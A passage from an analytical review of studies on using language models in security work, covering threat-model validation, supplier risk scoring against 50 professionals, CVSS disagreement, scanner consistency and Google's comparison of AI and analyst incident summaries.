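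| Extra material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| LLM | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and LLM | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the LLM found more real threats but also accepted more bogus ones. They marked 14 or 15 of the 20 threats as real on average, while students without it marked about ten. The LLM seems to have made students more willing to accept threats without making them much better at telling real ones from bogus ones. Those who had only the LLM averaged 14.7 correct decisions, compared with 14.3 for those with no extra material. Those who had both the LLM and the diagram did little better than guessing, which would give ten. With only about ten students per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

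All 21 students who used the LLM took the first advice it gave. Ten of them were new to security, nine had attended some lectures and only two had practical experience. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that this inexperience may explain the false positives. But the researchers kept the LLM conversations only for threats that a student marked as real, which weakens the finding. If a student rejected a threat that the LLM called real, the records would not show it. The paper also doesn't report how often the LLM's advice was right, so nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate from it.

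The ground truth is also debatable in places. In one bogus threat, an outsider without an account submits code to a repository. The researchers say GitHub's branch protection rules prevent this, but the repository's owner has to turn those rules on. A student who accepted the threat may have been thinking of a repository without them.

Mbaka and Tuma planned to run the main study with practitioners recruited online. Mbaka (2025) summarises the results in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a set of workshop slides, under the title "Less is more". Participants with some extra material did no better than those with none, and participants with both the diagram and the LLM did no better than those with only one of them. Mbaka also calls diagrams and LLM advice equivalent, a term that in the original plan referred to how useful participants found them. The pilot had found a small gain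 from the LLM, but the main study did not show a general improvement.

The slides don't include the number of participants or separate results for experienced ones, so they don't show whether experience protects people from bad advice. A related experiment, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is little help on this question because its participants were also students. It found that data flow diagrams did not significantly help 98 students who also had another kind of diagram. Experience may not protect professionals, since the analysts in Bono's phishing trial often accepted false verdicts.

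### What makes a threat report actionable

An engineer may accept that a threat is real and still not know what to do about it. Jawad and colleagues interviewed 15 people about this, including nine software engineers and four security experts. The researchers showed them two reports on an online system for vaccination records, one from Microsoft's tool and one from OWASP Threat Dragon, a free alternative. Neither tool used an LLM, so the answers provide a baseline of the complaints readers already had about automated threat reports.

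The participants most wanted a detailed account of each threat and a specific way to prevent it. They also wanted priorities and a short statistical overview. Microsoft's report came closer to this because it named particular technologies and showed which part of the diagram each threat affected. In the Threat Dragon report, 102 of 133 threats had descriptions such as "a generic spoofing threat". Six participants scrolled through so many of these that they missed the more detailed entries.

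Readers could not use the priorities in either report to decide where to begin, because Microsoft's tool marked every threat "High" and Threat Dragon marked every threat "Medium". Microsoft's report also put its advice on prevention inside the threat descriptions, where four participants failed to find it. The report gave no advice for some threats, and participants said a reader could take this to mean that no action was necessary.

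All 15 said it would be hard to make a firm security decision from either report, and none chose the highest confidence level. They still considered the reports a decent starting point for further analysis. The forestry experts had much the same view of their LLM-written document, and they too complained about generic content and unexplained scores. So readers' reluctance to act on a generated assessment is not simply a reaction to AI.

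LLMs can fix some of these problems. Verreydt and colleagues propose that a useful threat description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system in question. The face recognition example fits its system far better than "User can be spoofed". But LLMs can also repeat standard security advice mechanically. In one example from Verreydt and colleagues, STRIDE GPT presented an instruction to log every login attempt as a threat, although logging is a protection.

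Specific detail also makes mistakes harder to spot. Besides making correct threats more useful, the qualities that Jawad's participants asked for would make wrong ones more credible.

### An expert's threat model, or none at all

Whether an AI-generated threat model is good enough depends on what a team would have without it. Crossman and colleagues say that a manual threat model takes weeks or months, while Auspex produces one in minutes. Many systems never get a threat model at all. Grofsky (2025) cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications.

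Grofsky built AegisShield, an LLM tool for small organisations that lack the money and expertise to do threat modelling by hand. An automatic text comparison of more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 expert-written ones from 15 case studies found that their meanings were similar. Such a comparison can show that a tool writes the sort of thing an expert would write, but not that a small company using it would choose better protections.

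Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modelling, doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon. He accepts in the same essay, *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that they might improve security where the alternative is threat modelling by untrained people or none at all. He discloses there that he sits on the advisory board of IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling tools.

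He worries most about whether readers can judge the output, because judging a threat model takes some skill in making one and an LLM's confident tone is persuasive. He also says the output is tedious, so people get bored and stop reading carefully. In a later post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he calls an example from a newer model a bad threat model that is "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

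A polished but incomplete threat model may be worse than none, because the team may stop looking for threats, whereas a team without one at least knows that it has none. On the other hand, a team that has never considered its login system could benefit from even a mediocre list, provided that it treats the list as a set of questions to investigate. Mbaka and Tuma's pilot comes closest to testing this with inexperienced people, and the LLM made almost no difference to the number of correct decisions. But the students already had a list of threats to judge, so the pilot didn't test whether an LLM would help a team that had no list.

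An expert's threat model is not a very stable standard for judging an LLM's, because experts use different methods. One of Shostack's objections to the newer model's output is that it starts with assets and likely attackers, when he thinks an analyst should start by asking what the team is working on. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a method for organisations that rely heavily on cloud services and outside suppliers, includes attackers and assets among the five basic parts of every threat model. Either expert could therefore mark an LLM down for following the other's approach, regardless of which threats it identified.

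TRACE also requires that everything an LLM writes remain "candidate analysis" until a person has reviewed it. Each part of the model must link to a source document or be labeled as inferred. Each threat must link to a part of the system, and each recommendation to a threat or to something that needs protecting. If nobody can trace a claim, the team deletes it, rewrites it as an assumption or records it as an open question. A senior reviewer must approve the work at each main stage, and the LLM never makes the final decision on severity, on whether an attack would work or on what to recommend.

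These links would help with invented details, because a reviewer could see that no document mentions the database. They help less with missing threats, because a threat that nobody wrote down has no link to check. TRACE relies on the reviewer to catch those by adding what is missing before the team starts listing threats and looking for gaps again later. Beyer acknowledges that no controlled study has tested the method and that reviewers may still defer to the AI. The method also requires a senior reviewer, and the organisations with no threat models tend to lack one.

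## Risk scores from five models and fifty professionals

To decide what to fix first, a company needs someone to score how serious each threat is. Beyer's method, TRACE, leaves the scoring to people. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) compared people's scores with those of LLMs working alone. They had 50 professionals and five models score the same 18 answers from a supplier's security questionnaire. The models and the professionals mostly rated the same answers as riskiest, but the models' scores were much lower.

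The researchers wrote one question for a fictional supplier on each of the 18 CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices from the Center for Internet Security. They modelled the answers on real assessments, in which suppliers mostly report good news and admit a few weaknesses. They asked participants and models to act as security analysts at a medium-sized company and score each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). In this scenario, the supplier needed access to the company's network and data.

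Each model scored the answers in five separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the scores. The professionals filled in an online form without help. Half had at least ten years' experience.

| Supplier's answer | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| The software inventory covers about 85% of software, and staff update it by hand | 5.50 | 4.26 |
| Vulnerability scans take place every month | 4.50 | 2.58 |
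| The company reviews its own suppliers' security every year | 4.00 | 3.14 |
| All staff take security training once a year | 3.80 | 3.52 |
| The hardware inventory covers about 98% of equipment | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| The list of user accounts updates automatically, and staff promptly disable unused accounts | 2.90 | 1.10 |
| All 18 answers | 3.60 | 1.94 |

The gap between models and professionals was largest for the hardware inventory. Pinto and colleagues think people worried more about incomplete coverage, which makes sense because an attacker may need only one forgotten machine. They also suggest that models' judgments are closer to people's on external threats, such as those from other suppliers. But the gap was smallest for staff training, an internal matter.

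### Similar rankings, different decisions

The correlation between the models' average scores and the people's was 0.81. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two scores for one answer, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two sets of scores, and Σ means adding over all answers. Because the formula subtracts each set's average, the correlation doesn't show whether one set is lower overall. Differences in scale don't affect it either. If a person scores three risks 4, 6 and 8 and a model scores them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1.

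One answer, the software inventory, also accounts for much of the 0.81 correlation. Both groups gave it by far their highest score, and the correlation across the other 17 answers is about 0.66.

Companies usually act on how high a score is. A company might, for example, follow up on every answer with an average score of 3 or more. The study set no such cut-off, but its published averages show what would happen with one.

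| Who scores | Average score | Correlation with people | Answers to follow up (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 3.60 | – | 17 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Average of the five models | 1.94 | 0.81 | 3 |

Gemini's scores had the highest correlation with people's scores but the second-lowest average. A company that chose Gemini for its correlation and kept the old cut-off would stop following up on 14 of the 17 answers that people had flagged.

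The size of the difference depends on the cut-off. At 4, people flag three answers and the models' average flags one. A company could also choose a different cut-off for the models. At 1.15, their average would flag the same 17 answers as the people. That cut-off is easy to find once the scores are known, but it falls between the two lowest model averages, 1.10 and 1.18, so a small change in a new version of one model could undo the match.

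### Do the models underestimate risk?

The models gave lower risk scores than the 50 professionals. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate risk, but the study can't show this because a fictional supplier has no record of breaches to check either set of scores against.

Either set of scores is defensible. The supplier describes antimalware software on every device, encrypted logs and regular penetration tests, and someone who believes all of this could reasonably call the risk low. An experienced assessor may doubt some of it, because suppliers have a reason to look good and nobody had checked the answers. The scale is also vague, because the instructions didn't define a 3 or a 5.

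Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security. The others mostly worked in infrastructure, software or data. The 32 senior staff and experts gave an average score of 3.87, while the rest averaged 3.12. Pinto and colleagues take this as a sign that experience makes people more sensitive to risk, but experience could also make them more cautious than necessary. They add that experienced people score more consistently, but their figures don't support this, since scores varied equally in both groups, with an average standard deviation of 2.41.

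The standard deviation across all 50 people was 2.44, larger than the 1.66 gap between the people's average and the models'. Someone one standard deviation below the human average would have given a score of about 1.2, lower than the average model. With this much disagreement, a different group of 50 could easily have produced an average 0.7 points higher or lower for any one answer. Thirteen of the 18 human averages are within 0.7 of the cut-off of 3, so the count of 17 is not very stable either.

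The claim also fits some models better than others. According to the paper's text, every model gave significantly lower scores than the less senior participants did, with all p-values below 0.001. But the paper's table lists p = 0.32 for ChatGPT, so a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time if there were no real difference. ChatGPT averaged 2.92 against this group's 3.12 and scored seven of the 18 answers higher than they did. It also scored vulnerability scans and staff training higher than the full group of 50 did, and Gemini scored the software inventory higher.

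The low p-values for the other models are weaker evidence about people in general than they seem. The tests compared 18 pairs of averages, so they didn't account for how much the 50 people disagreed with one another. The low risk scores are still a practical problem for a company that replaces its assessors with one of these models, although its assessors might have been following up too many answers.

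### How much people disagree about severity

Security professionals disagree even when they use a detailed scoring system. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the industry organisation FIRST, is the standard one for software vulnerabilities. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network and how much confidential data the attack would expose. A fixed formula converts these values into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

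FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A vulnerability has the same base score on a hospital's patient database as on an unused test server. Assessors can adjust this score for a particular organisation using optional environmental metrics.

A single choice can move a vulnerability into another category. Cross-site scripting, for example, is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. A common form of it scores 6.1 (medium) if the assessor decides that the victim has to do something, such as click a link, but 7.2 (high) if no action is necessary and all other choices stay the same.

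Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities, including cross-site scripting. The assessors often disagreed about the attacker's route, whether a user had to act, and whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of the 59 changed a severity rating. The errors had more to do with the metrics than with the assessors' experience or knowledge of the instructions, which 30% had never read.

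In an earlier survey of 384 people that Wunder and colleagues summarise, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. The differing ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because the database's scores are also human judgements. Wunder and colleagues chose vulnerabilities and metrics that experts had already found troublesome, so their own results may exaggerate the disagreement in everyday scoring. Still, a CISO should find out how often two analysts would agree before rejecting a model's rating because it differs from an analyst's.

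In the sample, 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Similarly, most of the forestry experts would use a tool whose output none of them rated trustworthy.

### Four kinds of consistency

These studies use "consistency" to mean different things. The 2.44 in the questionnaire study measures disagreement between people, while the 68% in the CVSS study refers to people who disagreed with their own earlier judgements. The equivalents for LLMs are agreement between different models and agreement between repeated runs of one model. A good result on one of these measures is little evidence of a good result on the others.

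Pinto and colleagues report that each model was consistent across its five runs, but they publish only the averages, not the spread between runs. Unal and Celiktas (2026), in *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, measured consistency directly. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 15 scenarios, including the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, and ran each scenario ten times. The models chose options from a fixed list, and a formula turned the choices into a score. On average, GPT-4o made its most common choice 97.4% of the time and Gemini did so 98.2% of the time.

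GPT-4o and Gemini could still disagree. In one scenario, a computer used for drafting kitchen menus had a severe vulnerability but no network connection. GPT-4o's choices led to a score of 2.8 and Gemini's to 5.4. Each model's score hardly changed from run to run, so an engineer who tested only one of them would have had no hint that the other's score was different.

Consistency was far worse when models had to search for problems themselves. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a test on 50,000 lines of Java code. One scanner, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic instructions, ran three times and returned 45, 47 and 47 findings. Only six of roughly 35 distinct findings, or 17%, appeared in every run, and nearly half appeared only once. Two findings were rated critical in one run and high in another. A scanner based on the more expensive Claude Opus did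 only slightly better, with seven of about 28 findings appearing in all three runs.

The company also compared three scanners, including Anthropic's commercial product Claude Security, on the same code. Only three of the 59 distinct findings (5%) came from all three scanners, while 42 came from just one. The 5% figure needs some caution because one scanner returned only eight findings, which limited the possible three-way overlap to eight. The published numbers are also inconsistent. If 42 findings came from one scanner, 14 from two and three from all three, the scanners must have returned 79 findings in total, but the company reports only 63.

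Contrast Security has an interest in the outcome because it sells runtime application monitoring, which it recommends as the answer to unreliable scanners. Its results are still a useful warning against treating agreement as proof. The two clearest real vulnerabilities were an authorisation bypass and a flaw that gave users access to other people's data. Two of the three scanners found both, but the basic one missed both, so a team that kept only unanimous findings would have discarded them.

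These results don't contradict the 97% from Unal and Celiktas. Picking options about a short description leaves much less room for variation than deciding where to look in thousands of lines of code. Unal and Celiktas also used a setting that reduces randomness and counted individual choices rather than complete findings. A vendor's consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to do.

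### Using models in place of surveyed experts

Recruiting 50 professionals takes time, so a researcher might ask a model to answer in their place. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with surveys about work in SOCs. A survey measures what practitioners think, so the model's answers are wrong if they differ from the practitioners', even if its opinions are sensible.

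The researchers surveyed six SOC professionals about AI. They then gave six models, including GPT-4o, a description of each person's role and background and asked the models to answer as that person. The models' answers were only partly consistent between runs and rarely matched those of the person described.

The models were much more consistent when they predicted percentages for a whole group. Their predictions for an earlier study of 20 practitioners were nearly identical across ten runs, but most models' predictions differed substantially from the real percentages. The models' predictions also didn't match changes in the annual surveys that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, ran between 2017 and 2025. They weren't noticeably more accurate for surveys from before the models' training data ended.

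Real experts often gave conflicting answers, whereas the models tended to give moderate ones that resembled general best practice. If Pinto and colleagues had replaced their participants with simulated ones, they might have got a plausible average but lost the spread of 2.44, which is one of their most useful results. Six people are too few to represent SOC staff, although the comparisons with published surveys involved far more practitioners. Newer models may also do better. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using simulated answers to test a questionnaire before giving it to real people.

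### Why a stable score can still be wrong

As in the payroll server example, a model can make the same mistake in every run. Statisticians separate such errors from random ones in a formula for the average squared error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average score and the correct one, and variance measures how much the scores scatter around that average. Suppose the correct score is 7 and a model gives 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The variance is less than 0.01, but the bias is −4, so the average squared error is about 16. Another hundred runs would make the average more precise without bringing it closer to 7. Averaging several models helps only if their errors differ, and all five models in the questionnaire study gave lower scores on average than the people did.

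Conventional cloud security tools are an extreme case of stable scoring. They check an organisation's cloud systems against fixed rules, each with a severity. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) examined 599 rules that had produced 99,073 findings. Each rule always gave the same severity regardless of the system involved, so an open network port got the same rating on a server that nobody could reach as on one that faced the internet.

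Goldberg and Engelberg built an AI agent that investigates the context of each finding and adjusts its severity. They ran it on 9,967 findings that two commercial products had rated high in eight organisations' working environments. It lowered 58.5% of the ratings and raised 16.6%. In one example, a firewall group accepted traffic from any address, but the agent lowered the rating to medium because the equipment behind it was internal and had no connection to the internet.

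*Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent lowered some findings and raised others for 62 of 138 rules. For 57 of those rules, it did both within one environment. No fixed severity could have matched the agent's ratings for these rules. This variation is desirable if the agent is right, because the same rule can flag very different dangers.

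It is uncertain whether the agent's ratings are right. Automated checks of the live systems confirmed the fact behind the agent's decision in 99.4% of the cases they could settle, but a rating can be wrong even when that fact is true. For example, the equipment behind the firewall group may have no connection to the internet, but an expert could still consider the danger high because an employee's infected laptop could reach that equipment. To find out whether the ratings are right, outside experts would have to rate the same findings, as reviewers have done with some AI-written vulnerability reports.

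The agent also didn't rate any finding twice, so its consistency between runs is unknown. Both authors work for Sola Security, the company behind the agent, and a high rate of changed ratings makes the product look necessary. The agent's rules also favour downgrades, because one observed protection is enough to lower a rating, while raising one requires evidence of greater danger and a check for anything that might block the attack. Unal and Celiktas did nearly the opposite, telling their models to pick the more severe option when the information was ambiguous. Two tools could therefore rate the same weakness differently even if their models understood it equally well.

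### When a formula calculates the score

In many tools, the model answers smaller questions and a fixed formula combines the answers into the final score. This makes the arithmetic repeatable and lets a reader trace a score back to its parts, but the formula adds its own assumptions.

In the system that Unal and Celiktas built, the model selects options for 31 factors, such as the attacker's resources and the effect on confidential data. The weights came from a survey of 101 professionals. The system calculates a weighted average for likelihood, L, and another for impact, I, and the risk score is R = (L + I)/2. Across the 15 scenarios, the correlation with the median score of ten senior experts was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Gemini. The average difference between the models' scores and the experts' median was only about 0.6 to 0.7 points out of 10.

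The experts' scores were much closer to the models' than in the questionnaire study, but the experts had to use the same list of factors instead of scoring by intuition. This agreement suggests that both groups read the scenarios in a similar way. It can't show that the factors or weights measure risk well, because a bad formula would have affected everyone's scores.

In one test, a scanner falsely reported a severe vulnerability in a log file that couldn't run, on a company's payment system. The final scores were 3.9 and 4.4. Unal and Celiktas defend these scores as deliberate caution, since someone still has to check the alarm and the diagnosis could be mistaken. They also point to minimum values built into some factors, but the two minimums they calculate add only about 0.3 points. Much of the rest may come from averaging likelihood and impact. If likelihood is 0 and impact is 8, the formula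 gives 4, whereas multiplying them would give 0. If a team had hundreds of false alarms on important systems, this scoring would put them all in the middle of its queue.

Without special rules for protected or isolated systems, both models scored this false alarm even higher, at about 8.6. However, the rules also moved the scores for the 15 ordinary scenarios further from the experts' median. The average difference rose from 0.40 to 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.49 to 0.65 for Gemini.

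*Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos, 2026) compared scores that models gave directly with scores calculated by a formula from the models' yes-or-no findings. Five models examined 42 pieces of Java code for 16 secure coding practices, such as checking user input on the server. When the models also had to give an overall score from 0 to 1, they missed the reference score by 0.40 to 0.60 on average and scored equivalent code differently. The formula worked much better and usually separated secure code from vulnerable code.

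The comparison was somewhat biased against the direct scores. The reference came from the same formula, applied to findings by human experts, while the models had to guess scores without seeing it. Part of their error may therefore be a difference in scale, like the gap between people and models in the questionnaire study. The variation in scores between equivalent pieces of code is stronger evidence against asking models for a number directly.

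The formula also passes on the model's mistakes. It is a weighted harmonic mean:

T = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/rᵢ)

Here T is the trustworthiness score, wᵢ is the weight of a practice, and rᵢ is 1 if the code follows it and 0 if it doesn't. Taken literally, a single "no" reduces the whole score to 0, because dividing by 0 makes the sum infinite. Yarotskyi and colleagues wanted a severe penalty because one missing protection can be enough for an attack. But the penalty is just as severe when the model wrongly reports that a protection is missing, and a mistaken "yes" can hide a real weakness. The formula returns the same wrong score every time it receives the same wrong finding, and an engineer can discover either mistake only by checking the findings against the code.

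## Incident summaries compared side by side at Google

Incident summaries are easier to check than risk scores, because a reader can compare each sentence with the investigation notes. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 security analysts at Google do this for 50 real incidents. The analysts preferred a colleague's summary to a language model's 61% of the time. But after analysts corrected the model's drafts, two other analysts preferred the corrected versions to the colleagues' summaries in 77% of judgements.

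Google's analysts record evidence, theories and actions in a ticket as they work, so a ticket can contain statements that later turned out to be wrong. At the end, an analyst summarizes the ticket in a few sentences, covering what triggered the investigation, what responders did and what the attacker reached.

The researchers chose closed tickets from 2022 and 2023, partly because people were unlikely to have used a language model to write the original summaries. They gave each ticket, without its summary, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a prompt that Google's response team had already refined. The instructions were to write two or three sentences that a junior colleague could understand, without technical words or guesses.

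### Why accurate text beat fluent text

In the first experiment, 15 analysts read up to 15 tickets each. Every ticket came with a human summary and an AI summary, labelled A and B in random order, and the analysts chose the better one and explained why. In 211 comparisons, they chose the human summary 128 times and the AI summary 83 times. The researchers sorted the explanations into four themes: completeness, factuality (whether a summary's statements matched the ticket), concision (whether its length and level of detail were appropriate) and readability.

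| Quality | Complaints about the AI summary | Points in the AI summary's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factuality | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Concision | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The percentages are shares of the 211 comparisons, and one explanation could raise several points. Factuality was by far the most lopsided of these points. Analysts complained about factual errors in the AI summary 89 times and in the human summary nine times.

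The AI and human summaries were much closer in completeness. One AI summary left out that nobody had used an exposed key, a finding that could decide whether the incident was serious. But one human summary left out how the attacker got in and that the attacker had created several accounts. Analysts praised the AI summaries for including relevant details more often than they criticised them for missing some.

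The AI summaries were also easier to read, but this often mattered less than their mistakes. One summary stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, although nothing in the ticket supported this. Another implied that Google had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Both statements would seem plausible to someone who hadn't read the ticket.

The analysts had read the ticket, and 12 of the 18 people in the study had more than ten years' experience. Their choices therefore don't show that a reader who hasn't seen the ticket, such as a lawyer, would also prefer the accurate text to the fluent one.

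An earlier test at the company had the opposite result. In a blog post, Google (2024) reported that its security teams rated 50 AI summaries 10% higher than 50 human ones, without knowing who had written them. Google doesn't mention that the teams checked the summaries against tickets. If they judged the text alone, invented details would have done little to lower the AI summaries' ratings. The teams also gave ratings instead of choosing between two summaries of one incident, so the two results are hard to compare.

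The 42% figure is a rate of complaints, not the share of AI summaries that contained errors. About four analysts judged each incident, so one bad summary could attract several complaints. The researchers who sorted the explanations couldn't confirm the reported errors because they couldn't see the confidential tickets. Analysts may also have missed some errors, since they typically spent less than three and a half minutes on a ticket and both summaries.

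The four themes also partly reflect the instructions, which told the analysts that a good summary is complete, factually correct, concise and free of jargon. Practitioners elsewhere have named other qualities. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people from eight organisations about reports on security alerts. The interviewees' criteria included a clear main conclusion, specific next steps in order of priority, and a level of detail that suits the reader's role.

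### Why malware was the worst case

The analysts strongly preferred human summaries of malware incidents but were evenly split on phishing and on coin mining, in which attackers use a company's computers to generate cryptocurrency.

| Type of incident | Preferred human summary | Preferred AI summary | AI summary missing details | AI summary factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 33 (79%) | 9 (21%) | 62% | 40% |
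| Cloud intrusion | 29 (67%) | 14 (33%) | 23% | 51% |
| Exposed credentials | 25 (60%) | 17 (40%) | 38% | 43% |
| Coin mining | 21 (49%) | 22 (51%) | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 20 (49%) | 21 (51%) | 24% | 34% |

Malware summaries lost mainly because they left out details. Analysts complained about this in 62% of the malware comparisons, compared with 23% to 38% for the other types. Complaints about factual accuracy were about as common for malware as for the rest.

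The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. A malware summary may need to name the malicious files, explain how they survived a restart and describe how far they got before they were removed, which is difficult in three sentences without technical words. A phishing summary is easier to simplify because it can just say that an email arrived, whether someone entered a password and whether the security team reset it. The prompt also described a junior reader, while most of the judges were veterans who wanted the technical details.

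A factual error didn't always decide the choice in the coin mining comparisons. Analysts complained about errors in 42% of them and still chose the AI summary about half the time. Some of the errors were probably minor, and some of the human summaries may have been poor.

### The cost of checking a fluent draft

In the second experiment, 15 analysts prepared summaries of incidents they hadn't seen before. Each analyst usually wrote five summaries from scratch and edited five AI drafts. In total, they wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 drafts.

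In one case, the draft said that an intrusion attempt had targeted a cloud project and that the affected machine had been shut down and deleted. The analyst changed this to say that the machine was compromised and running malware, and that the attacker had probably got in through an administrator account with a weak password. The analyst also deleted the remark that Google's security systems had detected the attack. Several analysts found such remarks pointless, because there would be no ticket without a detection.

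The researchers measured the changes with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The median change was 85 characters, or 27% of the draft. A quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "blocked" to "not blocked" adds four characters, about 1% of a typical draft, and reverses the meaning.

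The analysts' own reports are more informative. The analysts said that they had corrected at least a few factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%) and that 20 drafts needed quite a bit of correction or more. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.208). Google had reported a 51% time saving in its blog post. One reason for the smaller gap may be that the analysts in the experiment first had to read an unfamiliar ticket, whether or not they had a draft. An analyst who had handled the incident would already know the facts.

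Checking also used up some of the time the draft saved. Suppose writing a summary takes two minutes once the analyst knows the ticket, checking a draft takes one minute, and repairing a bad draft takes another two. If q is the share of drafts that need repair, the average time with a draft is 1 + 2q minutes, so drafts save time only if fewer than half need repair. One analyst said the AI summary "works like a charm" when the facts are right but takes longer than writing from scratch when they aren't.

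Invented statements are particularly slow to check. An analyst can confirm a true statement by finding the note it came from, but has to read the whole ticket to be sure that, for example, the project's owner made no promise about security.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found similar problems when three AI tools answered questions about a collection of documents. Twelve of the 40 answers contained hallucinations, often several. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini.

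Some analysts deleted a draft and started again to avoid repairing it. One said they would use a draft if it read much like their own writing and otherwise write from scratch. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same all-or-nothing habit in live work. Another analyst saw a drawback even in a perfect draft, because writing the summary had always been their chance to step back from the case and check that the investigation had answered its original questions.

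The experiment doesn't show how often analysts over-relied on the drafts, because nobody planted mistakes in them or counted the errors left after editing. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that tired analysts could let mistakes through and suggest that a second analyst regularly review a sample of finished summaries.

### Doubtful writers and impressed judges

Thirteen analysts answered a survey about working with the drafts. Five thought their summaries were better with AI, five thought they were better when written from scratch, and three saw no difference. Seven preferred working with AI and five preferred working alone. Those who disliked working with AI mostly complained about fact-checking.

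Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments then compared each of the 75 edited drafts with the original summary of the same incident. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 116 (77%) of their 150 judgements, preferred the original in 17 (11%) and found the two about equal in the other 17. Before editing, the human summaries had been preferred in 79% of the malware comparisons. After editing, the analysts preferred the AI-assisted versions in 79% of the malware judgements, apparently because the editors had put back details that the model left out.

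Kramer and colleagues suggest that the analysts who edited the drafts may have worried too much about factual errors. That is possible, but the survey and the final comparison used different baselines. In the survey, analysts compared their edited drafts with summaries they wrote from scratch, while the two judges compared the edited drafts with summaries other people had written during real incidents, up to nearly three years earlier. An analyst could be right that AI made no difference to their own work and still produce a better summary than the old one.

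The original writers may have been rushing to get to other alerts. Analysts in the experiment were paid for the task and had a list of what a good summary should contain. They also wrote more, with a median of 345 characters compared with 264 in the originals. Any of these differences could have impressed the judges even if no model had been involved.

The 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have been a much better control group. If the judges had compared these with the originals too, the results would have shown how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from better working conditions. The 77% shows that an experienced analyst with an AI draft can produce a good summary, but not that the draft was the reason.

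There is clearer evidence that the analysts' corrections helped. In the first experiment, judges preferred the unedited AI summaries to the original summaries in 39% of comparisons. After analysts edited the AI summaries, different judges, who could also call a tie, preferred them in 77%. A change this large is unlikely to come from the new judges and the tie option alone.

### A human mistake that looked like a hallucination

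One analyst in the first experiment complained that a human-written summary had "what appears to be many hallucinations". The summary described a legitimate tool as malware and wrongly stated that a team had collected nothing. The researchers believe the analyst mistook it for the AI version, though the analyst may have been using "hallucination" to mean any false statement.

The mistake was weak evidence of whether a person or the model wrote the summary, because the model had made a very similar one. In another summary, it presented Google's internal codename for an incident as the name of the malware. People and models can both misread a name in a ticket, but readers now call the error a hallucination when they think a model made it.

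A wrong guess of this kind could affect a side-by-side comparison, because analysts who distrust AI may read the summary they take for the AI version more critically and find more errors in it. Hiding who wrote each summary doesn't fully prevent this, since the style gives hints. The AI summaries tended to be longer and more polished, while one analyst said a human summary read like notes from the ticket. The analysts may therefore often have guessed correctly, and some of their preference for the human summaries could come from believing that a person wrote them.

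A footnote about one analyst can't show how often this happened. The researchers didn't ask analysts to guess who wrote each summary, so nobody knows how accurate the guesses were or whether analysts' choices followed them. The researchers could easily have found out by asking after each choice.

### What newer models get wrong

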